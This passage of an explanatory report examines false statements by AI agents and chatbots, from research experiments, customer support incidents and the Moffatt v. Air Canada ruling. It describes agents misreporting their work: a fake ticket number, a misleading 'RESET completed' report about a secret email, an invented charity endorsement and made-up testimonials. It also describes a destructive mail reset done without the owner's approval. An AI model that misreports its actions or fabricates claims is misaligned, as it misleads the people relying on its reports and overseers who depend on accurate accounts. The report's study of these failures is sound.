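Asking the agent whether it is telling the truth is no better. Mitchell describes how Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos about the outdoors, spent days in April 2026 trying to get Facebook's support agent to pass his request to a person. He asked whether it was really doing so and said he felt he was being lied to. The agent insisted that it was passing the request on and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had invented the ticket to satisfy him, it answered "Yeah, kinda" and said the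 number was fake. The admission was probably true, since he had been getting nowhere for days. But it came from the same agent as the earlier claim, in reply to a leading question, and only Facebook's ticket system could have shown whether the ticket existed.

### A name and a team signature

The signatures on both messages also hid that an AI had written them. A customer who gets an email from "Sam" will probably picture an employee who knows the company's rules or can ask a colleague, and "Customer Happiness Team" suggests several such people. Both signatures implied that a person had checked the answer, and the customer had more reason to rely on that than on anything else in the message.

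Companies have a commercial reason to give chatbots a name and a personality. According to the University of Sydney article, such chatbots tend to win more trust and satisfaction, but they also disappoint customers more when they fail than plainly mechanical ones do. The reaction to Sam fits this. Some users complained about the lack of transparency as well as the policy, and Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human".

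An AI label might have led BrokenToasterOven to ask for a second opinion before posting. It might also have made Reddit readers more sceptical, if the quoted email still showed the label. It would probably have helped the toilet paper customer less, because they were already suspicious and had no obvious way to reach anyone else.

### Who the corrections reached

Who Gives A Crap had the easier job because it knew which customer had received the wrong price and could write to them directly. Neither Mitchell nor CXM reports whether the company looked for the same typo in other customers' emails or reread the agent's other replies about the price rise. They also don't give the dates of the emails, so "immediately" could mean minutes after the agent's reply or days later, when a journalist called.

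Cursor had to correct a claim that had spread to people it couldn't identify. Truell sensibly replied within hours in the places where the claim was circulating. But Reddit moderators locked the discussion and removed the original post, which would have stopped new readers from believing the claim but also made it harder for earlier readers to find the correction. News coverage spread the correction further over the next few days, although Anysphere did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune, which published Goldman's article.

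Nobody has measured how many of the people who believed the first post saw any of this. The later confusion on Cursor's forum is poor evidence that the correction failed, because people were similarly confused before Sam's email.

Anysphere could easily have reached more of them. It presumably kept the emails Sam had sent, so it could have searched them for the false rule and written to everyone who received it. A notice inside Cursor would have reached many of the Reddit readers, since they were customers too. Customers who had already cancelled would have needed an email, because they no longer had a reason to open Cursor. None of the published accounts mentions any of these steps.

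## An agent that said it had deleted a secret

In February 2026, an agent in a research experiment reported that it had deleted an email containing a password, but the email was still in its mailbox. Unlike the invented device rule and the wrong toilet paper price, this was a false report of an action, and the person who received the report had no way to check it.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and a rented computer each. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, files and other tools.

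The researchers were looking for kinds of failure and did not try to measure how often each happens, so we can't infer from a single episode how common false reports of deletion are. The software was also at an early stage. In the web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

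### "Email account RESET completed"

Natalie Shapira, one of the researchers, tested whether an agent called Ash would reveal a secret to its owner, another researcher named Chris Wendler. Shapira asked Ash whether it could keep a secret. Ash agreed, within limits, and Shapira emailed it a made-up password.

The agent soon revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was. It wrote that it would reply "silently via email only", but posted this on Discord, where other people could read it. Shapira then asked the agent to delete the email.

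The agent's mail program, Eppie, had no command for deleting a message. When Shapira kept pressing, the agent offered four options:

- reset the whole account, which it said would delete all of the emails
- stop syncing the email and treat it as if it didn't exist
- try again to reach the mailbox through a web browser, which had been unreliable
- have Shapira delete the email from the sent folder in Gmail.

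The agent recommended the last option, but Shapira asked for the reset. The agent first looked for alternatives, then presented the reset again as a "nuclear" solution. After Shapira confirmed the choice, the agent ran the command and wrote "Email account RESET completed."

The agent could no longer use its email. "You broke my toy," wrote Wendler, who had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The researchers had needed until the following day to get it working the first time, with help from a second AI tool. Wendler also checked the mailbox on Proton's website and found the email still there.

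### Three copies of one email

Eppie is a mail *client*, a program that fetches messages from a mail provider and displays them. The mailbox itself is on the provider's *server*, in this case a computer run by Proton. This is why someone who deletes a mail app from a phone can still read the messages on a laptop. The setup steps in Eppie's *How to use Proton Mail in the console* reflect this separation, since the user first creates a password for Eppie and then connects a mailbox with a Proton address and the mailbox's own password.

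The email with the password therefore existed in at least three places:

| Copy | Location | Effect of the reset |
|---|---|---|
| In the mail program | The agent's computer | Erased |
| In the agent's mailbox | Proton's server | None |
| In Shapira's sent folder | Google's server | None |

A November 2025 copy of the Eppie program's instructions says that the reset command "resets the application and erases all its data". This means the application's own data, but an agent could easily take it to include every email in the account. ClawHub's *Eppie Email CLI*, a later guide for agents, lists the same command as "Reset local data", which is clearer.

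The agent had reset the mail program, so its closing message was partly true. The message was so misleading because the agent had said earlier that a reset would delete all the emails. Anyone who compared the message with the log, as Smyth and colleagues did with file reviews, would have found that the agent ran the command it reported. To see that the message was misleading, they would also have needed to know what the command does.

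The option the agent recommended had the same flaw. Deleting an email from the sent folder removes only the sender's copy. If Shapira had taken this advice, Wendler's mail software would have stayed intact, but the password would still have been in the agent's mailbox.

The agent sensibly asked for Shapira's approval before running a destructive command, but this didn't help because neither of them checked whether the reset would work. Shapira also had no authority over Wendler's mail setup. The warnings may even have made the reset more convincing, since most people would expect a "nuclear" solution to destroy the email it targeted.

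### The check that Shapira could not run

Wendler found the email by looking at the mailbox on Proton's website, which shows what is on the server and doesn't depend on Eppie, the mail program the agent had reset. Checking Eppie would have been misleading, because a newly reset mail program has no mailbox connected and shows no messages. The agent could have taken the empty list as proof that the email was gone.

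The agent could have run a similar check by reconnecting Eppie to the mailbox and downloading the messages. The email would have reappeared. The agent could also have tested the command safely beforehand by following ClawHub's guide, which tells agents to use a separate folder for destructive runs. If it had connected a second copy of Eppie, in its own folder, to the same mailbox and then reset that copy, it would have seen that the first copy could still fetch every message.

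An agent with a proper delete command would still need to check that the message was gone. In the version of Eppie that ClawHub describes, deleting a message moves it to the Trash folder, and only deleting it again from Trash is permanent. An agent that ran the command once and reported the email as deleted would be wrong, and anyone with access to the mailbox could still read the password. The agent would have to sync the inbox and Trash with the server before checking both, because the program's own list may be out of date.

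Even an empty mailbox would not prove that the password was gone. The agent had read the email, so the text had probably passed through the service that ran its language model. OpenClaw agents also keep notes in ordinary files, and a note containing the password would have survived any change to the mailbox.

Shapira could not do any of these checks. A sender can't log in to the recipient's mailbox, and Shapira's own sent folder would have looked the same whatever the agent had done. Wendler, the agent's owner, could have checked in a minute, but Shapira wanted to keep the password from Wendler and so could hardly ask for a search. Shapira had only the agent's message, whereas a customer waiting for a refund can at least look at their bank account.

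### What other audiences heard

The day after the reset, Wendler asked the agent to summarise the previous day and post about it. The agent wrote a long account on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that had 2.6 million registered within its first weeks. The post included the line "Nuclear options work".

Other agents could read the post as advice, and any that followed it would disable their owner's mail and leave the sensitive email on the server. There is no evidence that any agent did so. But the post also revealed to a much larger audience that Shapira had shared a secret, although the request was meant to leave less trace of it.

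A day later, acquaintances outside the lab told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests". In the entry, the agent accused Ash of having "accessed and deleted confidential information (Natalie's password) without authorization" and called this credential theft.

Most of that was wrong. Shapira had given the agent the password and asked it to delete the email, the email was still on the server, and the password was fictional. The words "without authorization" were closer to the truth, but in a different sense, because Wendler had never approved the reset.

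The entry has since disappeared, and the published account doesn't establish where the other agent got its information. The Moltbook post seems the most likely source. If so, the second agent turned a boast into an accusation and kept the false claim of deletion. Someone defending Ash would probably have argued about whether it had permission, and both sides would have taken the deletion for granted. (Claims can change even more when agents work together, as when a charity's refusal became an endorsement.)

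Even the researchers blurred the difference between the mail program and the server. The original paper says in one place that the agent deleted "the owner's entire mail server". If it had, the copy that Wendler found on Proton's website would also have been gone. The web version changes some such passages to "local email installation" and "mail application". But on the project's home page, Shapira and colleagues still write that the agent destroyed its mail server, and in their list of press coverage they quote a university news article about agents "erasing entire email servers". Readers may well overestimate the damage and assume that the secret was safe.

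| Audience | What the message suggested | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira, as the requester | The email was gone | It was still in the agent's mailbox |
| Moltbook readers | A reset is a drastic but effective way to delete a secret | It disabled the agent's mail and left the secret in place |
| Readers of the "arrests" list | The agent had stolen and deleted a password | Shapira had shared the password, and the email still existed |
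| Readers who heard that the agent had erased a mail server | The mailbox was gone | The agent had erased only its local mail setup |

Nobody surveyed the people and agents who read the messages, so the table shows only what each message suggested. Shapira was running a test and may have doubted the agent's report from the start.

### What a real requester might have done

Nobody lost anything in the experiment, because the password didn't open any account. But suppose someone has emailed a real password to a colleague's agent by mistake. If the agent replies that it can't delete the email, the obvious response is to change the password. That takes a few minutes and makes every copy of the old one useless, including copies nobody has thought of. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent in the experiment could have suggested changing the password.

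Someone who believes the email is gone has much less reason to change the password, so they leave it as it is. The colleague can still read it, as can anyone else who gets into the mailbox. If someone uses it to break into the account six months later, the victim may not suspect the email, because they think it no longer exists, and might spend days looking for the leak elsewhere.

In an honest reply, the agent would have said that it could erase its own mail setup but could not delete the message from Proton's server, and that Shapira should change the password. That reply would have been more useful to the requester than a successful deletion, which would have left any other copies untouched.

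A false report of deletion can do more lasting harm when the secret is something the sender can't change, such as a medical diagnosis. The sender could still ask the agent's owner to delete the email unread, or warn the person it concerns, but only if they know that the email still exists. (A sender who has no agreement with the owner may also find it harder to recover any loss, which is a question of liability to outsiders.)

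Other reports about security can mislead in the same way. An agent might wrongly tell a manager that it has cancelled a former employee's access to the company's files, or that last night's backup is complete. A customer may eventually notice that a refund is missing from their bank balance, but the manager may not discover these errors until the former employee uses the access or the original files are lost.

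The best check is usually to try whatever the agent's work should have made possible or impossible. The manager can try to sign in with the former employee's account, or restore a file from the backup. The owner of a mailbox can search for the deleted message on the provider's website. Someone in Shapira's position can't run a check like this, so they should change the password whatever the agent reports.

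## A charity's refusal that agents passed on as an endorsement

In late 2025, several AI agents emailed charities to promote a tool they had built. They wrote that Heifer International, a charity that works against hunger and poverty, had endorsed it, but Heifer had turned the tool down twice. Like Cursor's one-device rule, this was a false assurance about a fact, but several agents contributed to this one.

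The episode comes from a long-running experiment in which Sage, a non-profit, gives each agent a computer and an email account, puts the agents in a group chat and sets them a goal. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers' report of November 2025, reconstructs the episode from the agents' emails and notes. The goal in this case was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and set out with three other Claude agents to promote it.

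Heifer was the only charity to answer. Two of its representatives declined the tool, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had at least engaged with its message, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof" (evidence that other people approve of something).

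### From refusal to "deploying globally"

The claim grew stronger over tens of emails. Several agents wrote them, so the table lists the versions from weakest to strongest, not strictly by date.

| Version of the claim | Source | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Heifer can't accept the request | Heifer, in its replies | Heifer's actual decision |
| Heifer read and reviewed the tool | Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning | A polite refusal |
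| Heifer declined the tool but "validated" it | Sonnet 4.5, to the other agents | Its own inference |
| Heifer finds the tool "valuable" | Sonnet 4.5, in an email | Nothing |
| Heifer tested how fast the tool loads | Sonnet 4.5, to the charity GiveDirectly | A test by another agent, o3 |
| Heifer has fully adopted the tool | Claude Haiku 4.5, in an email | Nothing |
| Heifer has validated the tool and is "deploying globally" | Opus 4.1, in an email | Nothing |

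The first exaggeration was small, since a reply does show that someone at Heifer read the email, though not that anyone opened the tool. After that, the agents treated the most flattering reading of each version as fact when they wrote the next.

The agents also added details that nobody had given them. In one email, Sonnet 4.5 named Heifer's senior director as the person who had tested the tool. Haiku 4.5 added one or two more charities that were supposedly about to start using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that Heifer had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.

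The false claim about the loading test is the hardest of these to catch, because a test did take place and Sonnet 4.5 changed only who had run it. If someone at GiveDirectly had timed the pages and got a similar result, they might reasonably have believed the rest of the email.

### Why the agents did not correct it

Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received no reply from Heifer themselves. They relied on Sonnet 4.5's summary, and an agent that has only a summary can't tell if it is wrong. A lead agent that copies a subagent's "all files reviewed" is in the same position. The summary accurately included the word "declined", but the later emails omitted it and kept "validated".

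Opus 4.1 had better information, because it had received its own refusal from Heifer and interpreted it correctly. Its memory file, which the software adds to every prompt, recorded both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. AI Village calls this doublethink, meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The early emails, at least, can be read more charitably. Heifer had sent two replies, and Opus 4.1 had received only one of them. A charity can refuse a tool while one of its staff praises it, so both replies could have been true. But a charity doesn't deploy a tool globally after refusing it, and Opus 4.1 could see the refusal when it wrote that Heifer had deployed the tool globally.

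Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested how models handle a memory of this kind. Six agents read invented documents and wrote what they learned to a shared memory. A separate model then answered a question using only that memory. When the memory contained one false statement and nothing to contradict it, the model repeated the false statement in 97 to 99% of tests. This is unsurprising, since the model had no other source, but it did decline to answer whenever the agents had added nothing to the memory.

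A true statement beside the false one helped a good deal. Only 15% of answers gave the false version alone, and another 29% gave both. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four models, mentioned the false version in 16% of these tests, compared with 60% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The true statement helped less as the number of false ones grew. With three or more false statements and only one true one, 42% of answers gave only the false version.

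Opus 4.1's emails changed in a similar way. The first ones combined the rejection with the "social proof", like the answers that gave both versions, and later ones gave only the endorsement. A newer model might have done better with the same notes, but the model's age may matter less than the task, since Opus 4.1 was writing to persuade charities rather than to answer an experimenter's question correctly.

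### Retelling and persuading

Experiments suggest that repeated retelling alone, as in the children's game of telephone, would not have turned a refusal into a claim of a global rollout.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts. Of the 26 details they tracked in a short news article about library renovations, fewer than nine on average were left at the end, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but hedges such as "likely to increase" often disappeared after a single step. This fits the loss of "declined", which had qualified the claim that Heifer had "validated" the tool.

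The same chains also made exaggerated texts more modest. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all of them were close to 4.4. The tentative versions had become firmer, but the overconfident ones had softened by more. This counts against the idea that claims always grow as agents pass them on. It doesn't prove that "deploying globally" would have shrunk in a neutral chain, because how sure a text sounds is different from how much it claims.

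Strong models change very little when they are told to pass on everything. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent work briefs of twelve facts each through six handoffs. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts on average in every message format. Asking it to analyse the brief at every handoff made the messages longer but hardly affected their accuracy. A very small model kept 61 to 82% of the facts.

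Zeng also planted an error in the small model's chains by changing one person's name after the third handoff. The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name did in unaltered copies of the same chains. It had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts, so the model copied the error without building on it. The model couldn't have corrected the error, because nothing else in the brief showed that the name was wrong. Opus 4.1 could have corrected its own, because Heifer's refusal was in its notes.

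The agents promoting the benefits tool were trying to get charities to adopt it, not to relay a message accurately, and nearly all their falsehoods made the tool look better. A second campaign gives some evidence that this goal was the main cause of the falsehoods. The same agents had built a daily puzzle game and were emailing games journalists and podcast hosts about it. They had no misread refusal to pass around, but their emails still began to include false claims, usually after the first five to ten.

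Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up activity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and player numbers. Its only reasoning before it made up the numbers was that it needed "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That reads like an item from a sales email template, which the model filled in although it had no figures.

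Sonnet 4.5's summary therefore explains why the agents all chose Heifer as their endorser, but not why they wanted an endorser so badly. Without the summary, they would probably have invented a different one.

All of these models date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all accurate. That is a small sample, since the puzzle emails typically took five to ten messages to go wrong. But GPT-5 also sent only seven, and it repeated the Heifer claim and made up endorsements, so the low number can't be the whole reason for Gemini's accuracy.

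### Discussion, warnings and better sources

Discussion among the agents might not have helped much. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate questions of fact, common sense and morality after giving some of them a passage that pointed to a wrong answer. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others. When one of the three had read the passage, the debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among three copies that didn't communicate, one of which had also read it. The two agents without the passage usually outvoted the third, but they seldom got it to change its answer.

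In the Heifer case, each agent wrote its own emails without a vote, so a sceptical majority would not have stopped the others from sending theirs.

A warning is easy to add and helps somewhat. Becker and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to the prompt that the extra information might be unreliable. This raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points under voting when all three agents had read the false passage, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy, probably because the others had already stated their answers.

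Li and colleagues tested rules for what can enter the shared memory. The best of their practical rules accepted a statement only if it came from a source labelled as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. With this rule, the model that relied on the memory gave false answers in 6 to 9% of tests, compared with 22 to 47% for most of the other rules that let it answer at all. But the rule did not check whether the label was accurate, and when the researchers attached an official label to a reworded falsehood, the model repeated it 70% of the time.

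Sonnet 4.5 would have been easy to mislabel in this way, because it had corresponded with Heifer directly and any sensible system would treat it as the best-informed agent on the subject. It would be safer to store Heifer's email itself in the shared memory and have agents quote from it whenever they mention the charity. An agent could still misread the email, but the other agents could notice the mistake.

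### What arrived, and what changed

The four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks for the charity campaign and the puzzle game. Most contained errors, and only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The organisers seem to have corrected their report on the number sent. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quoted it in December 2025 with the word "sent", where it now has "attempted to send".

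The invented email addresses probably prevented more harm than any safeguard did. If an agent counted emails to those addresses as outreach, that was another false success. Heifer, whose name the agents were using, had no way of knowing what other charities were reading about it.

The organisers changed the agents' instructions only after a different incident. On Christmas Day 2025 they gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, who was furious. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, then announced that the organisers had told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He added that they should probably have done this when the agents first began writing to organisations about poverty.

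Willison argues that errors were bound to happen, and that the real mistake was letting agents email strangers without a person reviewing the messages. He also points out that it is hard to replace an instruction with a technical block, since an agent with a web browser could sign up for a free email account elsewhere. But a reviewer would have needed to see Heifer's reply, because "Heifer International validated our tool" looks ordinary to someone who hasn't seen the refusal.

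By Christmas, the agents had one good habit, which was checking an action against a record before reporting it. Before Opus 4.5 reported that it had emailed Pike, it checked that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. This confirmed only that the email had been sent. An email to an invented address also appears in the Sent folder, and the notice that it could not be delivered arrives later. The count also doesn't show whether the contents of the messages are true.

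Agents in the project still pick up mistakes from one another. *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, a fundraising appeal by a later agent, gemini-3-1-pro, originally gave the previous year's total as $232, a figure the agent had seen on another agent's page. The real total was about $1,984. After someone pointed this out, the agent put a correction at the top of the post, where returning readers would see it. The agents that wrote about Heifer could have sent a correction to the few dozen people their emails had reached, but the organisers' report doesn't mention one.

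### Gaskell and the sponsors

A single agent can make the same kind of claim without being misled by other agents. On 1 April 2026, people interested in AI met at a hotel in Manchester for an evening of talks. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), describes it as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell". Gaskell is an agent running on OpenClaw, the same software as the agent that wrongly reported deleting a password. The site lists the hotel, a data company and a consultancy as sponsors. The Guardian reported that Gaskell had falsely implied to sponsors that the event would have press coverage.

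The false claim was about publicity, which is a large part of what a sponsor gets in return for its support. Everything else a sponsor could look up, including the venue, the speakers and the programme, was real. An implied claim is also harder to challenge than a stated one, because the agent may never have written a sentence that is false by itself.

A sponsor needed to know whether any journalist had already agreed to come when the agent wrote. The quickest way to find out would have been to ask for the journalist's name and write to them, just as a charity that received one of the other emails could have written to Heifer. Searching for the event afterwards could mislead a sponsor, because the Guardian's article is itself press coverage. A sponsor who found it might conclude that the agent had been right all along, even if no journalist had agreed when it wrote.

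## Moffatt v. Air Canada: a discount promised by a chatbot

A sponsor who paid for an event because of a false promise of press coverage might want the money back. The best-known ruling on whether a company must pay for its chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the wrong rule for claiming a discount. The false statement was about a policy, as with Cursor's one-device rule.

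### The answer and the link inside it

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete.

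Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. By Moffatt's account, an employee said the discounted fare would be about $380 each way. No evidence in the case shows that the employee mentioned when to apply for the discount. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

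Moffatt had applied the day before flying home, so the request for the return ticket came before that trip was complete. The tribunal did not discuss this, perhaps because it saw only part of the page. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by AI, describes the airline's actual rule as stricter, requiring an application before booking.

### The five elements

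Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term *negligent misrepresentation*, but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one. It is a civil wrong, in which someone reasonably relies on a careless false statement and loses by it. Under a test from the Supreme Court of Canada, the claimant has to prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service, and Rivers found that this was enough.
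2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot, and its employee had admitted the problem.
3. The company made the statement carelessly. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
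5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

A claim can fail on any of these. Three weeks later, in *Yeung v. Costar Home Energy Ltd* (2024), Rivers applied the same test to a salesman's text message about government rebates for attic insulation. The customer said he had expected the rebates to cover the whole cost, but the salesman had called his figures an estimate, and the customer received $1,788.60, which was within the estimated range. Rivers therefore found no misrepresentation. A chatbot's statement that a customer "may qualify" for a discount would likewise be harder to sue over than a definite procedure like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave.

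### How the tribunal reached $650.88

Damages for misrepresentation should put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Air Canada produced no evidence of that fare, so Rivers assumed any evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380. He then added the taxes and charges that Moffatt had left out.

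| Flight | Fare | Charges | Tax | Total in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Toronto, as paid | $695.00 | $62.12 | $37.86 | $794.98 |
| To Toronto, discounted | $380.00 | $62.12 | $22.11 | $474.23 |
| To Vancouver, as paid | $681.00 | $67.12 | $97.26 | $845.38 |
| To Vancouver, discounted | $380.00 | $67.12 | $58.13 | $505.25 |

The two discounted flights come to $979.48. Rivers subtracted this from $1,630.36, which he gave as the total Moffatt had paid, and got $650.88. He then added $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, bringing the order to $812.02.

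The calculation contains two small errors, both of which lowered Moffatt's award. The tickets actually cost $1,640.36, and the discounted flight to Toronto adds up to $464.23, so the award should have been $670.88.

In effect, Moffatt got the price the chatbot had promised. That makes sense here because the discount existed and Moffatt could have had it by applying in time. If a chatbot invented a discount, a truthful answer would have left the customer paying full price or not flying. The same measure of damages might then give the customer much less than the promised discount, or nothing.

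### Who answers for the chatbot

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also free the company from liability for what its human employees tell customers. Rivers read it as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

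The wording of the separate-entity claim comes from Rivers, who was summarizing an argument the airline barely made. News coverage tends to present the claim as the airline's own, as National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* does. Rivers's conclusion has had little criticism. In an email discussion among private-law scholars that included Daly (2024), Kelvin Low wrote that it "must be correct" whatever technology a company uses.

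The reasoning applies less clearly to an agent that is not part of a website, such as the one that signed Cursor's support emails as "Sam". Courts in Hamm and Hangzhou have since considered more directly whether a chatbot's statements count as its company's own.

### Whether Moffatt should have clicked the link

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

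The airline's best argument is the link, but he said little about it. The correct page was one click away, and Moffatt had hundreds of dollars at stake. If reading the page took $2 worth of Moffatt's time and could save $650, it was worth doing even at an error rate of one chatbot answer in 300.

But Moffatt had no reason to expect the page to contradict the answer. People tend to assume that a link supports the statement it accompanies, and in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even random citations made answers more believable. Moffatt had also spoken to an employee, apparently without learning of the rule.

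As with refund confirmations, one check by the company would have saved every customer from having to check. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the same mismatch affected every customer who asked about bereavement fares. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons also read the decision as based on the airline being better placed than the customer to make sure its information was accurate.

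Customers may still have to check what a chatbot tells them. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable "in the circumstances", and a customer who already knew the real rule, or who was offered a flight to Toronto for a dollar, would probably lose.

A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might also affect a company's liability. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted by National Magazine, asks whether a customer can reasonably rely on an AI they know can be unreliable. The law firm McMillan recommends such warnings in *A Word of Caution* but says they may not fully protect a company.

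A German court has since rejected a similar defence. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a Munich ruling of June 2026 on Google's AI-written search summaries, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The parallel with Moffatt is only partial, because the publishers were outsiders complaining about what other people might believe.

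### Contract terms nobody produced

Air Canada's remaining defence was that its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, excluded the claim. The airline described the terms but did not supply them, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. *Moffatt* therefore doesn't settle whether a company can use its terms to avoid liability for a chatbot's mistakes. Low asked what the terms were and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer.

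Contract terms can matter when they are in evidence. In *Knight v. Air Canada* (2022), the tribunal applied the airline's rule that refunds go back to the original form of payment, although it decided the case on another ground.

### How much weight the decision can bear

Other courts don't have to follow *Moffatt*, and neither does the tribunal itself. In another case the same day, Rivers described one of the tribunal's earlier decisions as "not binding on me". Hedley (2024), who started the scholarly discussion, called the problem "rather superficially analyzed". The parties may be partly responsible, since an employee represented the airline and, as Daly notes, parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers.

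The finding of carelessness has the least support. Air Canada gave no evidence of how it had built, tested or updated the chatbot, and Rivers did not say what reasonable care would have involved. A company that could show months of careful testing would have a much better argument, and *Moffatt* offers little guidance on how to answer it.

The tribunal heard no evidence about what type of chatbot Air Canada used, but National Magazine quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the company developed it before generative AI became available. McMillan suggests that it may have used prewritten answers, one of which was wrong or out of date. An employee could have caught such an error by proofreading.

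A generative agent, by contrast, might answer 99 customers correctly and invent a rule for the next, so the company has no fixed text to proofread. Reasonable care would instead require steps such as testing the agent on many questions or checking its answers against the written policy. A company that knows its agent often makes false statements, and still uses it without such checks, would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the next one.

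Later rulings have so far shown little support for *Moffatt*. Rivers did not cite it in *Yeung*, and another tribunal member did not cite it that September when holding an airline to its employee's promise. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) think South African courts could plausibly adopt *Moffatt*'s reasoning, but report that no published case there has yet tested the question.

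### If the false statement is about an action

Rivers decided *Visscher v. Air Canada* (2024), which involved a false confirmation of a booking, on the same day as *Moffatt*. Nothing in the decision suggests that an AI agent was involved, but one could cause a similar situation.

In March 2023, a snowstorm in Toronto left three passengers in Aruba without a flight home to Vancouver. Air Canada emailed them a new itinerary through Chicago and Seattle, leaving the next day. One of them followed the link to confirm it, and a page displayed the new flights. When they returned to the airport, United Airlines could not check them in for the first flight. They got home on a different airline, two days later than planned in the new itinerary.

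Rivers found that Air Canada had never properly issued the tickets. The passengers couldn't prove this, since they had only a travel agent's account of what a United representative had said. But Air Canada could have shown that it had issued the tickets and produced no evidence, and Rivers held this against it. The airline also suggested that the passengers had failed to confirm the flights, which Rivers rejected because they had a screenshot.

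He treated the case as ordinary negligence and the failure to issue tickets as the careless act. The passengers therefore recovered $1,870.16 for hotels, food and transport after the new itinerary should have begun, but nothing for the night before. If they had sued over the false email instead, their loss could have been counted from when they believed it. They might have argued that they would have booked with another airline at once if the email had been truthful, though they would have needed evidence that seats were available.

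The reasoning in *Moffatt* would probably apply even more strongly to the traveller with the false hotel booking. No page contradicts the agent's message, so the traveller's reliance on it is easier to defend. The company's carelessness is also easier to show, because it could have looked up the booking before the agent confirmed it. If the traveller cancels a $150 fallback room and the only one left on Friday costs $240, the loss is at least $90.

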